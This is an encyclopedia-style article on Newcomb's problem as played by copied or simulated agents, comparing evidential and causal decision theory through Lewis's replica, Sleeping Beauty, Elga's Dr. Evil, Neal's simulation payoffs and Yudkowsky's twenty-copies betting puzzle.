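# Newcomb's Problem with Copies: How Duplicated Agents Should Choose, and Whether Their Lifespans Matter

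## Newcomb's problem and the first duplicates, 1969 to 2004

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A player chooses between taking one box and taking two. A predictor has already put money in one of the boxes, or left it empty, depending on which choice it expected. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It became famous in the field because two principles that usually agree give opposite answers to it.

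In some later versions, the predictor makes its prediction by copying the original player. A copy, or duplicate, is a physical or simulated being who faces the same choice and cannot tell whether it is the original. Copies raise questions that the 1969 game does not, because a copy's choice may have different effects from the original's, and a copy may care about its own fate but not about the original's money. The predictor may also switch the copy off as soon as it has chosen, or let it live for decades. Decision theorists disagree about which of these facts should change how a copy chooses.

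### The standard game

The player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the player to choose at random.

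| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that earlier writers often left unstated. The predictor is equally likely, with probability R, to be right about people who take one box and people who take two. Players have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. They care only about money, value it in proportion to its amount, and play once, so nobody takes one box to build a reputation. Nothing a player privately knows about herself should change her estimate of the probability that the prediction is right, given her choice. Otherwise, she could think she is harder to predict than other people, and R would no longer be the right probability for her.

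### Evidence, effects and advance plans

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things stand. The player supposes that she has chosen an act and works out its expected value: the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability on that supposition. She then does the same for the other act. With a predictor of accuracy R the sums are:

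- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

The second line simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. Taking one box is therefore worth more when R × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, or when R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects she expects to be best. The player's choice has no effect on what the opaque box contains, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Let q be her credence, or degree of belief, that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the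 comparison. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, as two-boxing does here.

Martin Gardner let Nozick write his March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, after Nozick had gone through the letters responding to an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

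Many one-boxers held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which in this game they are not. Nozick had formulated this position in 1969 but rejected it because of cases like that of a man who does not know whether S or T is his father. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also inclines carriers towards scholarship. The man mildly prefers an academic career to professional baseball. Choosing academia would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so if he goes by the evidence he will play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since playing baseball would not change who the man's father is.

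He cautioned that anyone who offers a clear case like this one as a parallel to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is harder, and that the explanation must not give a reason for deciding the two differently. One-boxers can reply that a prediction of this very choice is more closely linked to it than a gene is to the career it influences.

William Bamberger, an economist, defended taking both boxes. He argued that one-boxers mistakenly compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when the question is what a given person would get from each choice. Two-boxers still expect to go home with only $1,000, even though they know that most one-boxers go home with a million. Several of Nozick's correspondents regretted that rational people would do worse than irrational ones in this problem, but did not change their minds.

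That regret suggests another way to judge a choice. Before the game begins, the player can ask which rule she would want to follow in it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call the answer the *ex ante* optimal policy; a plainer name is "best advance plan". In a game with copies, the player picks the plan assuming that every copy will follow it. Against a predictor who is 75% accurate, planning to take one box is worth $750,000 and planning to take both is worth $251,000, so here the best advance plan agrees with EDT.

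CDT's advice about plans depends on whether the player makes them before the prediction. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who works from the player's DNA at birth. A plan made later cannot affect the prediction, so CDT still favours taking two boxes, which is why they judge plans evidentially. If the predictor has yet to examine the player, however, a causal theorist can consistently bind herself to taking one box, since her commitment will help cause the million to be in it. She would still say that a player who reaches the boxes without that commitment should take both.

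### Lewis's replica

The calculations so far leave out how the predictor works. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) argues that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on the outcome of some process and that outcome could warrant one. For Lewis, the best such process is simulation, which means making a replica of the player, putting it in a replica of the player's situation, and seeing whether it takes the thousand.

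For Lewis, a replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate of the player, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, as long as it matched the player in the respects that bear on the decision. The match did not have to be very accurate. Lewis let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. He then averaged the credence that the replica will decide as the player does if the player takes the thousand and the credence that it will do so if the player declines. EDT and CDT recommend different choices once that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is again 0.5005 when r is 0.001.

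The most readily available replica of a person facing a choice is another person facing the same choice, and this led Lewis to the prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, two people who cannot communicate each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Lewis's version uses the sums from Newcomb's problem. Each person may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines.

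| | The second player declines | The second player takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first player declines | Each gets $1,000,000 | First gets $0, second gets $1,001,000 |
| The first player takes the $1,000 | First gets $1,001,000, second gets $0 | Each gets $1,000 |

The dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each prisoner serving as the other's predictor. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars. He also receives a million if and only if the other prisoner, who probably thinks as he does, declines the thousand, and nothing he does now affects whether that happens.

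Philosophers dispute how widely the equation holds. *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel, 1991) argues that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. José Luis Bermúdez later criticized Lewis's argument, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defended it. Lewis granted that the theories do not conflict when the two prisoners are too unlike each other or too likely to choose at random. That exception does not apply to twins who reason alike, and the twin prisoner's dilemma is still used as the simplest game between a person and a near-copy.

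Lewis thought players should take the thousand in both games, however sure they are that they will decide alike. A player's choice has no effect on whether he gets his million, and taking the thousand leaves him a thousand richer. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had not followed his own points to their conclusion. Leslie imagined an exact double of himself in another half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, the double must throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing", and held that it is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". A causal theorist can accept the guarantee and still deny that one throw causes the other. The two sides agree on everything that will happen in both halves of the universe, but disagree about whether the good results that a choice guarantees without causing are a reason to make it.

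Lewis wrote throughout as a player who knows he is not the replica. But a good enough replica would have the same memories and the same view of the boxes, and would be just as sure of being the player. Later writers used this to argue that the player may be the simulation. Their argument needs an account of how someone should divide their confidence among the people they might be.

### Sleeping Beauty

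A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world is like. A person could know the complete history of the world and still not know which of its inhabitants she is. Philosophers describe a person's position in a world as a centred world, which is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time.

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced many philosophers to the standard example, which resembles the forgetful driver and other game theory puzzles about lost memories. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

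Halfers answer one half, because Beauty knew the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, and on waking she learns nothing that rules out either outcome. Thirders answer one third, because over many runs about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Both camps assign equal probability to the two tails wakings.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
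| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Elga reached one third without relying on long-run frequencies. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they would feel the same to her and exactly the same facts about the world would hold on either day. Her credences in tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday should therefore be equal even before she learns how the coin landed. The researchers can toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking, since they only need the result to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads would then concern a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and should be one half. Her credences in heads-Monday and tails-Monday should therefore be equal too. Since all three credences are equal and sum to one, each is one third.

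Both answers have an awkward consequence. If a halfer learns that it is Monday and revises her credences in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4), or two thirds, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. A thirder must accept that Beauty goes to sleep with a credence of one half and foresees waking with a credence of one third, even though she expects neither to gain new information nor to reason badly in between. Elga accepted this, saying that Beauty's place in time becomes relevant to the coin's outcome only when she wakes. Lewis defended one half in reply, and philosophers still disagree.

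The same two rules apply to copies, with people in place of wakings. Halfing keeps the prior odds of each possible world and splits each world's share among the beings in it who might be oneself. Thirding weights each world by the number of such beings. Suppose a woman is left uncopied if a coin lands heads and is copied nine times if it lands tails, so that ten people wake after tails. A halfer who wakes has a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/20 in being each of the ten people in the tails world. A thirder has a credence of 1/11 in each of the eleven possibilities, including heads. The halfer's credence that she is the original is therefore 11/20 (1/2 + 1/20), and the thirder's is 2/11.

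The two rules differ only when the number of copies is uncertain. As Cooper and colleagues note, both divide credence evenly among the copies within a single world. Elga's next paper on the subject defended that even division.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are reading the message. If within ten minutes Dup does what would amount to deactivating the station and surrendering, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him.

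Dr. Evil does not care what happens to duplicates. Because Dup has the same memories, either of them could reason that he is safe on the moon and that the threat applies only to Dup. Elga concluded that whoever reads the message should be exactly as confident of being Dup as of being Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. The case involves no predictor, and EDT and CDT agree about it. If the reader is Dup, surrendering causes the Force to treat him well, so a causal theorist with enough doubt about who he is will also surrender.

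Elga called the principle behind this Indifference. It requires equal credence in two positions only when they lie in the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside. It does not support the claim that a person is as likely as not to be a brain in a vat, because the vat hypothesis describes a different world, which the person may have good reason to think improbable.

Elga argued for equal credence using the case of a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. In Elga's expanded version, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads while Al sleeps, and they duplicate him however it lands. Whoever wakes is in one of four positions: heads and Al, heads and the duplicate, tails and Al, or tails and the duplicate. Elga made three claims about that person's credences.

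1. The credence in heads is 10%, since waking brings no news about the coin.
2. Given that he is Al, the credence in heads is still 10%, since the coin had no bearing on who he is.
3. Given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the credence in heads is again 10%.

Heads-and-Al is one-ninth as probable as tails-and-Al, by claim 2, and one-ninth as probable as tails-and-duplicate, by claim 3. The two tails positions must therefore be equally probable, and since tails has a probability of 90% in all, each has 45%. Heads-and-Al is a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. The total probability of being Al is 5% + 45%, or 50%.

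Only the third claim is controversial, and Elga defended it with another story. This time the researchers let only one person wake: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. The other goes into a coma. The person who wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the position claim 3 describes. Elga thought the person learns nothing about the coin by waking, because someone was going to wake with these memories either way. If Al could trust his memories of being Al, he could conclude on waking that the coin had landed heads, despite its 10% chance of doing so, but a waking duplicate could conclude the same just as confidently and be wrong.

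The conclusion left Elga uneasy because it meant the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his own state of mind and all facing torture if they surrendered. When he read the message, he would probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains facing torture if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions of his own.

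Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objected that Elga had mistaken uncertainty for risk. The spin of a roulette wheel is a risk, because the player does not know the result but has good reason to give each slot a definite probability. Whether a war will break out in the coming decades is uncertain, because there is no comparable reason to give it a definite probability. Weatherson proposed to represent such uncertainty by a range of probabilities. The symmetry between Al and his duplicate shows that both hypotheses deserve the same range, but it does not narrow that range to one half. The range might be 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1.

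Weatherson located the error in Elga's treatment of the coma story. On waking, the survivor learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga used the known 10% chance of heads to set the probability that the survivor is Al, but the survivor's uncertainty about who he is may just as well make him uncertain about the probability of heads. In Weatherson's comparison, a man rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and a neighbour who knows nothing about horses hears him celebrating a win. The neighbour now knows that the die showed a two if and only if horse two won. Before hearing him, she gave a two a probability of one sixth, but she can no longer be sure of that figure.

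Weatherson also raised the case of infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers. If a duplicate gives equal credence to having each number, each credence must be zero, and the zeros add up to zero, even though the duplicate is certain of having some number. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) raised a different objection to the coma step. They argued that it is circular because its key claim is justified only for someone who already accepts Indifference, though they consider Indifference reasonable.

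If Dr. Evil thinks torture is ten times as bad as giving up his plans, he should surrender when his credence in being Dup is above 1/11. Elga's value of one half is well above that threshold, as is every value in a range from 0.4 to 0.6. A range from 0 to 1 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't settle what he should do. Weatherson's objection is therefore most damaging in its extreme form. Most of the later work on copies and Newcomb's problem treats equal credence within a world as a safe assumption.

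### What a game with copies must specify

A game with copies has to specify four facts that the standard game leaves out: how many copies there are, what each one's choice causes, what each one values, and how long each one lives. The early examples vary in which of these they specify.

| | How many | What each choice causes | What each one values | How long each one lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
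| Lewis's replica | One original, one replica | The replica's choice settles whether the original's million arrives; the original's own choice settles only whether he gets the $1,000 | The original wants money; Lewis left the replica's wants open | Lewis left this open |
| Lewis's prisoners | Two similar people | Each settles his own $1,000 and the other's million | His own money | Both live to collect it |
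| Dr. Evil | One original, one copy | Dr. Evil's surrender saves the Earth; Dup's affects only how the Force treats him | His own safety and, for Dr. Evil, his plans | Dup outlives the choice |

A change to any one of these can reverse the verdict. The brain race reverses it by changing only the numbers. With one Dup and 200 vat brains, the reader's credence in being Dup falls from 1/2 to 1/202, and his credence in being one of the brains who must not surrender rises to 200/202.

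Causal decision theory (CDT) judges choices by their effects, so it treats a replica whose choice puts the million in the box differently from an original who arrives after the box is full, even if neither can tell which of them he is. What the agents value can matter as much as what their choices cause. Suppose Lewis's two prisoners both want the largest total for the pair. A prisoner who declines gives up $1,000 but causes the other to receive $1,000,000, so CDT favours declining regardless of how alike the two are.

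Lifespan matters to the choice of a copy who values only what happens to itself. The threat against Dup works because he will still exist when the ten minutes are up. If the Force deleted him the moment he answered, he would have nothing to fear from refusing, and Dr. Evil would have no reason to surrender.

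## The argument that you may be the simulation, 2005 to 2026

Lewis thought simulation was the ideal way to predict a player, but he did not ask how the player could tell that she was not the simulation. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that she could not. He thought one-boxers could therefore expect the million without believing that a choice can affect the past.

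Aaronson defined "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." By that definition, a machine that predicts a person as well as she could predict herself contains another instance of her. To show what predicting a choice of boxes might require, he imagined a player who remembers a summer camp counsellor scolding him over some hidden candy bars. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor who foresees this must have reproduced both the memory and the whim. Aaronson called the problem "you-complete", borrowing from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. He claimed that anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes a person will take can predict anything else about her.

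If that is right, the predictor has already run a copy of the player who deliberated over the same boxes. The player cannot prove that she is the original by pinching herself, because the copy does the same. Aaronson concluded that she should take one box, since the copy's choice determines whether the million goes in the box and she may be the copy. He repeated the argument in his 2013 book *Quantum Computing since Democritus*.

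Some readers of the post suggested that a coin toss or quantum randomness would defeat the predictor. Aaronson replied that the predictor only needs to know the probability p that the player takes one box, and can then put in the million with the same probability. The player's expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when she is certain to take one box.

A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that a player could base her choice on any feeling or childhood memory. Another commenter doubted this, because people have limited powers of calculation and cannot base a decision on anything whatsoever about themselves. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that the predictor must reproduce whatever the choice might depend on, and so must create another instance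 of the player at least at the moment of choosing.

Wolfgang's later comment is harder to answer. If Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted it. The check would not involve a copy, so a player who realized this could take both boxes and probably find the million. Aaronson's only reply was a joke about how brutal the prediction business is. His camp story shows that some choices would be very hard to predict without a copy, but a player with a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem may be easy to predict from a questionnaire.

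The statistician Radford Neal had thought of the argument much earlier. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) recalls writing a paper on it twenty years before, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He now presented it as a warning that people accept a fantastic assumption in a thought experiment and then reason as if everything else were normal. Predicting a difficult choice with near-certainty would take brain measurements and computing far beyond anything available, though a very accurate predictor sounds only mildly fantastic because everyone predicts other people daily. A player in a world with such technology cannot assume that she is made of flesh and blood.

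Neal also used the argument against Nozick's best-known case for two-boxing, in which an imaginary friend can see into the opaque box and, whatever he sees, wants the player to take both boxes. Neal replied that the friend may not exist if the player is a simulation, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking only the opaque box. This reply works only if the friend is as unsure as the player about whether they are in the simulation, because a friend who knows he is looking into the real box would still recommend taking both.

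### The payoffs of the original and the simulation

In 2026, Neal worked out the numbers for a version in which the predictor scans the player in an examination room and runs one simulation of her deliberations on a fast computer. The simulation includes her surroundings, because her choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor fills the opaque box if the simulation "takes" only that box. The original then enters the room with the boxes. Neither knows whether she is the original or the simulation, and both want the original to get as much money as possible.

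The payoffs below are what the original receives. "You" are whichever of the two is deliberating.

| | You are the original, and the simulation takes one box | You are the original, and the simulation takes both | You are the simulation, and the original takes one box | You are the simulation, and the original takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
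| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse whenever the player is the simulation. A causal theorist therefore needs to know how likely the player is to be each of the two, but not what the other one will do, since the gain is the same in both of the original's columns and in both of the simulation's. With equal credence in being the original and being the simulation, the expected gain from taking one box is:

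½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

An evidential theorist also averages over the two possibilities, but she treats her choice as evidence of what the other agent chooses. Let R again be the predictor's accuracy, which here is the probability that the original and the simulation make the same choice.

- If she is the original, the sums are those of the standard game, and taking one box is worth more by R × $2,000,000 − $1,001,000.
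- If she is the simulation, taking one box secures the million for the original, who collects another $1,000 in the unlikely event of choosing differently. Taking both boxes gets the original $1,000 at most. Taking one box is worth more by $1,001,000 − R × $2,000.

The average of the two gains is R × $999,000. At 99% accuracy, the gains are $979,000 for the original and $999,020 for the simulation, with an average of $989,010. EDT therefore favours one-boxing at any accuracy above zero, whereas in the standard game it does so only above 0.5005. Lower accuracy reduces the gain from one-boxing if she is the original, but slightly raises it if she is the simulation. Neal regards low accuracies as unrealistic here, because a simulation good enough to be mistaken for the player should usually choose as she does.

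EDT's figure is almost twice CDT's when the predictor is nearly perfect. If both the original and the simulation switch from two boxes to one, the original's winnings rise by $999,000, from $1,000 to $1,000,000. The simulation's switch adds $1,000,000, and the original's costs $1,000. Under CDT, the player counts only what her own switch causes, and because she does not know whether she is the original or the simulation, she expects the average of the two effects. Under EDT, she also counts the other's switch, to the extent that hers is evidence of it. EDT's figure therefore shrinks as the predictor's accuracy falls, while CDT's stays the same.

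CDT's figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy only if wrong predictions occur because the original and the simulation choose differently. In 2006, Neal also imagined a case in which the simulation is highly accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant does so 30% of the time, the simulation's choice of one box raises the chance of the million from 30% to 70%, and the gain CDT calculates from one-boxing falls to $199,500, which is still large.

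### Consciousness, credence and shared interest

The result depends on three premises. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a thinking person would be conscious. Some philosophers hold that it might instead be a "zombie", which processes information as a person does but experiences nothing. Neal accepts that the player would then know she is the original, because she knows she is conscious. He would treat a zombie simulation like any other statistical forecast and take both boxes.

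CDT's advice therefore depends on whether the simulation is conscious, even if its output and the contents of the box are the same either way. EDT's advice does not, because even a zombie's choice would match the player's. If the player argues that they are conscious, so they must be the original and should take both boxes, an accurate zombie would reproduce that argument and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. A causal theorist has to accept that outcome, as two-boxers do in the standard game.

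The second premise is equal credence in being the original and being the simulation. Elga's principle of Indifference does not strictly apply, because Neal's simulation is slightly imperfect and its experiences may differ from the original's. But the argument hardly depends on the figure of one half, because the possible gain is a thousand times the possible loss. CDT therefore favours one box whenever the player's credence in being the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Weatherson's objection to precise credences makes no difference unless the range he allows extends almost to zero.

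The third premise is that the simulation cares how much money the original gets. Aaronson simply assumed this. When a reader worried that a predictor could do anything with the boxes in a simulated world, Aaronson answered that the simulated player's goal was still to maximize the real player's earnings. Neal suggested in 2006 that the simulation might feel sympathy for the original, or that the player might already have planned to give the money to charity. The charity version is more secure because it does not require either player to care about the other.

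In 2026, Neal went further and doubted that a simulation could coherently be indifferent to the original. To be indifferent, it would have to care about "me" but not about people who closely resemble me. Neal argued that a person changes from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about "me" in this sense would not care about her own future self, but egoists plainly do. An egoist could reasonably reply that she cares about the people she will turn into, and that a simulation will never turn into the original. Neal grants that a wholly indifferent simulation that will be switched off whatever it does should choose as if it were the original.

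However, CDT still favours taking one box even if the simulation cares only partly about the original, as long as it values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original.

Someone might also object that a player who could be the simulation is not in Newcomb's problem, because the problem stipulates that she chooses after the predictor has filled the box. Neal is willing to accept this and conclude that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. He sets aside the possibility that there is only a simulation, with no original and no money. That possibility would not change the verdict, since neither choice would then gain or lose anything.

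### Whether anyone could run the simulation

In a world of classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure a brain as precisely as it liked and calculate what the brain would do next. In quantum mechanics, the no-cloning theorem rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so perfect simulation of a person is impossible. But a choice might depend only on coarser features of the brain that a predictor could measure. Neal thinks such measurements would probably allow a conscious simulation quite similar to the player, though for some players the simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

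*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) treats the question as open. Aaronson explores, without endorsing, a view on which microscopic quantum details make some human choices uncertain in Weatherson's sense, so that nobody could assign them reliable probabilities. His 2005 answer about coin tosses assumed that the predictor could at least learn the probability p. If the 2013 view is correct, nobody could build the predictor that his argument needs.

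Digital agents would not present this difficulty. Neal remarks that a predictor could exactly copy an AI running on a standard digital computer, run the copy faster in the same artificial surroundings, and obtain a perfect prediction. He distinguishes this from the standard problem, which concerns how humans should choose, and doubts that the right choice must be the same for an AI as for a human. The right choice for an AI might depend on whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce only one, it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to give equal credence to being the original and being the copy.

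### Prediction from categories

In 2006, Neal said that anyone treating Newcomb's problem as a paradox should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. His 2026 paper describes a less accurate method that needs neither. The predictor groups people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, education, height or brain volume, and measures how often members of each group take one box. People may not act the way they say they would in a hypothetical case, so Neal's unscrupulous predictor convinces a sample of people that they are in the real game and watches what they do.

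In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in a player's group, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can equalize these figures at 77% by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group.

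Other evidence suggests that moderate accuracy does not require a copy. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to type the letters G and H in any order and guessed the next letter from patterns in what they had already typed. It was right about 70% of the time. He also cites an experiment by Soon and colleagues, who used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds in advance and with about 60% accuracy, which of two buttons a person would press. A careful decision about a million dollars may be harder to predict than a key press, but EDT and CDT already disagree at an accuracy of 50.05%.

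None of these methods creates a second being who faces the boxes. The player can be sure that she is the original and that her choice does not affect what the opaque box contains, so Neal recommends taking both boxes.

If the player knows too much about the method, EDT will also recommend taking both boxes. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then provides no further evidence about what the box contains. EDT and CDT conflict only if the player does not know which group she is in or what its members usually do.

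To persuade one-boxers, Neal simplified the game so that the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose all adults in Toronto learn that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box, and that every player's opaque box holds the million if the figure is 80%. A player who considers herself typical should be 80% confident that the majority would choose as she does, so EDT favours one box. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational, but in this game every player's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

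An evidential theorist could reply that the player should compare typical one-boxers with typical two-boxers across many cities, rather than players within one city, because her choice is evidence about which kind of city she lives in. In that comparison, the one-boxers would be richer. Neal's simplified game makes the disagreement easier to see, but the evidential theorist can still keep her method.

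Neal also relies on a story from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor bases its prediction on which variant of a gene the player has. If a genetic test revealed her variant, the player would know what the opaque box contained and would take both boxes whatever the result, so Neal thinks she should also take both without the test. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this step. Her choice is evidence of what the box contains only before the test, so he sees nothing irrational in choosing differently before and after it. Assuming otherwise, he says, begs the question against EDT. Neal finds the causal advice clearer in this case because two-boxing yields $1,000 more under every possible connection between choice and prediction.

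### Whether the argument defends causal decision theory

Many people feel strongly that one should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong, and this feeling is a large part of the case for EDT. Neal thinks it does not support EDT over CDT if accuracy of, say, 99.99% requires a conscious simulation, because CDT also favours one box in that case. He believes that at the lower accuracies statistical prediction can achieve, a clear understanding of the causes supports taking both boxes. CDT would then give the right answer in both cases.

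The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about identity is no defence of CDT. Suppose Lewis's two prisoners have identical minds and neither knows which of them he is. Each still wants money only for himself, so under CDT he should take the $1,000 whichever prisoner he is, and neither gets the million. Uncertainty about identity does help CDT in Neal's game, because the original and the simulation want the same person to have the money.

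Neal would accept this description of the prisoners and deny that it counts against CDT. He thinks taking the $1,000 is correct for people who care only about their own money, and that our discomfort with the choice is a moral reaction to their selfishness. He uses the simulation to work out what CDT recommends in one kind of game, and does not claim it makes CDT cooperative in general. Anyone who believes identical, selfish prisoners should decline the $1,000 still has a reason to reject CDT, and the possibility of being a simulation does not remove it.

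A predictor might also try to remove the player's uncertainty about whether she is the simulation by simulating an agent with different values. Suppose the original wants the money for a hospital, and the predictor simulates someone who reasons exactly as she does but wants it for a museum. Both face the same kind of choice, so the simulation could still predict hers well. If she knows about the procedure, she can tell from her wish for a hospital that she is the original, and CDT favours taking both boxes.

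But the simulation must not know that wanting a museum marks it as the simulation, or it would no longer reason as the original does. The predictor would have to deceive it into thinking that the original wants a museum too. A player who knows this cannot be sure that the predictor has told her the truth, so she may be the simulation. If she is, however, her choice would win the million for someone who wants to spend it on a museum. If she cares nothing for museums, CDT still favours both boxes. Different values can therefore defeat the argument by removing the shared interest, even if the player cannot tell whether she is the simulation.

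Neal leaves aside the case in which the player merely suspects a simulation, but his payoffs can be extended to it. Suppose she thinks the predictor probably used statistics but may have run one conscious simulation that shares her interest in the original's money. If she is a halfer, her credence that she is the simulation is half the probability that the predictor ran one, so CDT favours one box once that probability exceeds about 0.2%. If she is a thirder, she gives extra weight to the world with two players in it, and the threshold is 0.1%. A player facing a human predictor with today's equipment can reasonably put the probability below either threshold. This would be harder for a player who has seen a predictor get thousands of difficult cases right, and CDT may then favour one box even though she thinks she is almost certainly the original.

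## Whether each copy can decide for itself, 2009 to 2026

In Neal's game with one simulation, a player using causal decision theory (CDT) can ignore what her counterpart does, because her gain from taking one box is the same either way. When the result depends on several copies, she can no longer ignore them and has to decide whether to treat their choices as fixed or assume they will match her own. A betting puzzle showed that a copy can easily go wrong by mixing the two approaches.

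### Twenty copies and a vote

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Outlawing Anthropics*, imagined an experimenter who puts a person to sleep and wakes 20 copies of her in separate rooms. An unknown binary digit of pi serves as a coin flip. If it is 1 ("heads"), 18 copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0 ("tails"), two wake in green rooms and 18 in red. All the copies care equally about one another. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if everyone he asks says yes.

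| | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Total if everyone asked says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 gain $1 each | 2 lose $3 each | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 gain $1 each | 18 lose $3 each | −$52 |

Before she goes to sleep, the person considers heads and tails equally likely. Saying yes in green rooms has an expected value of ½ × $12 − ½ × $52, or −$20, so she wants her copies to say no.

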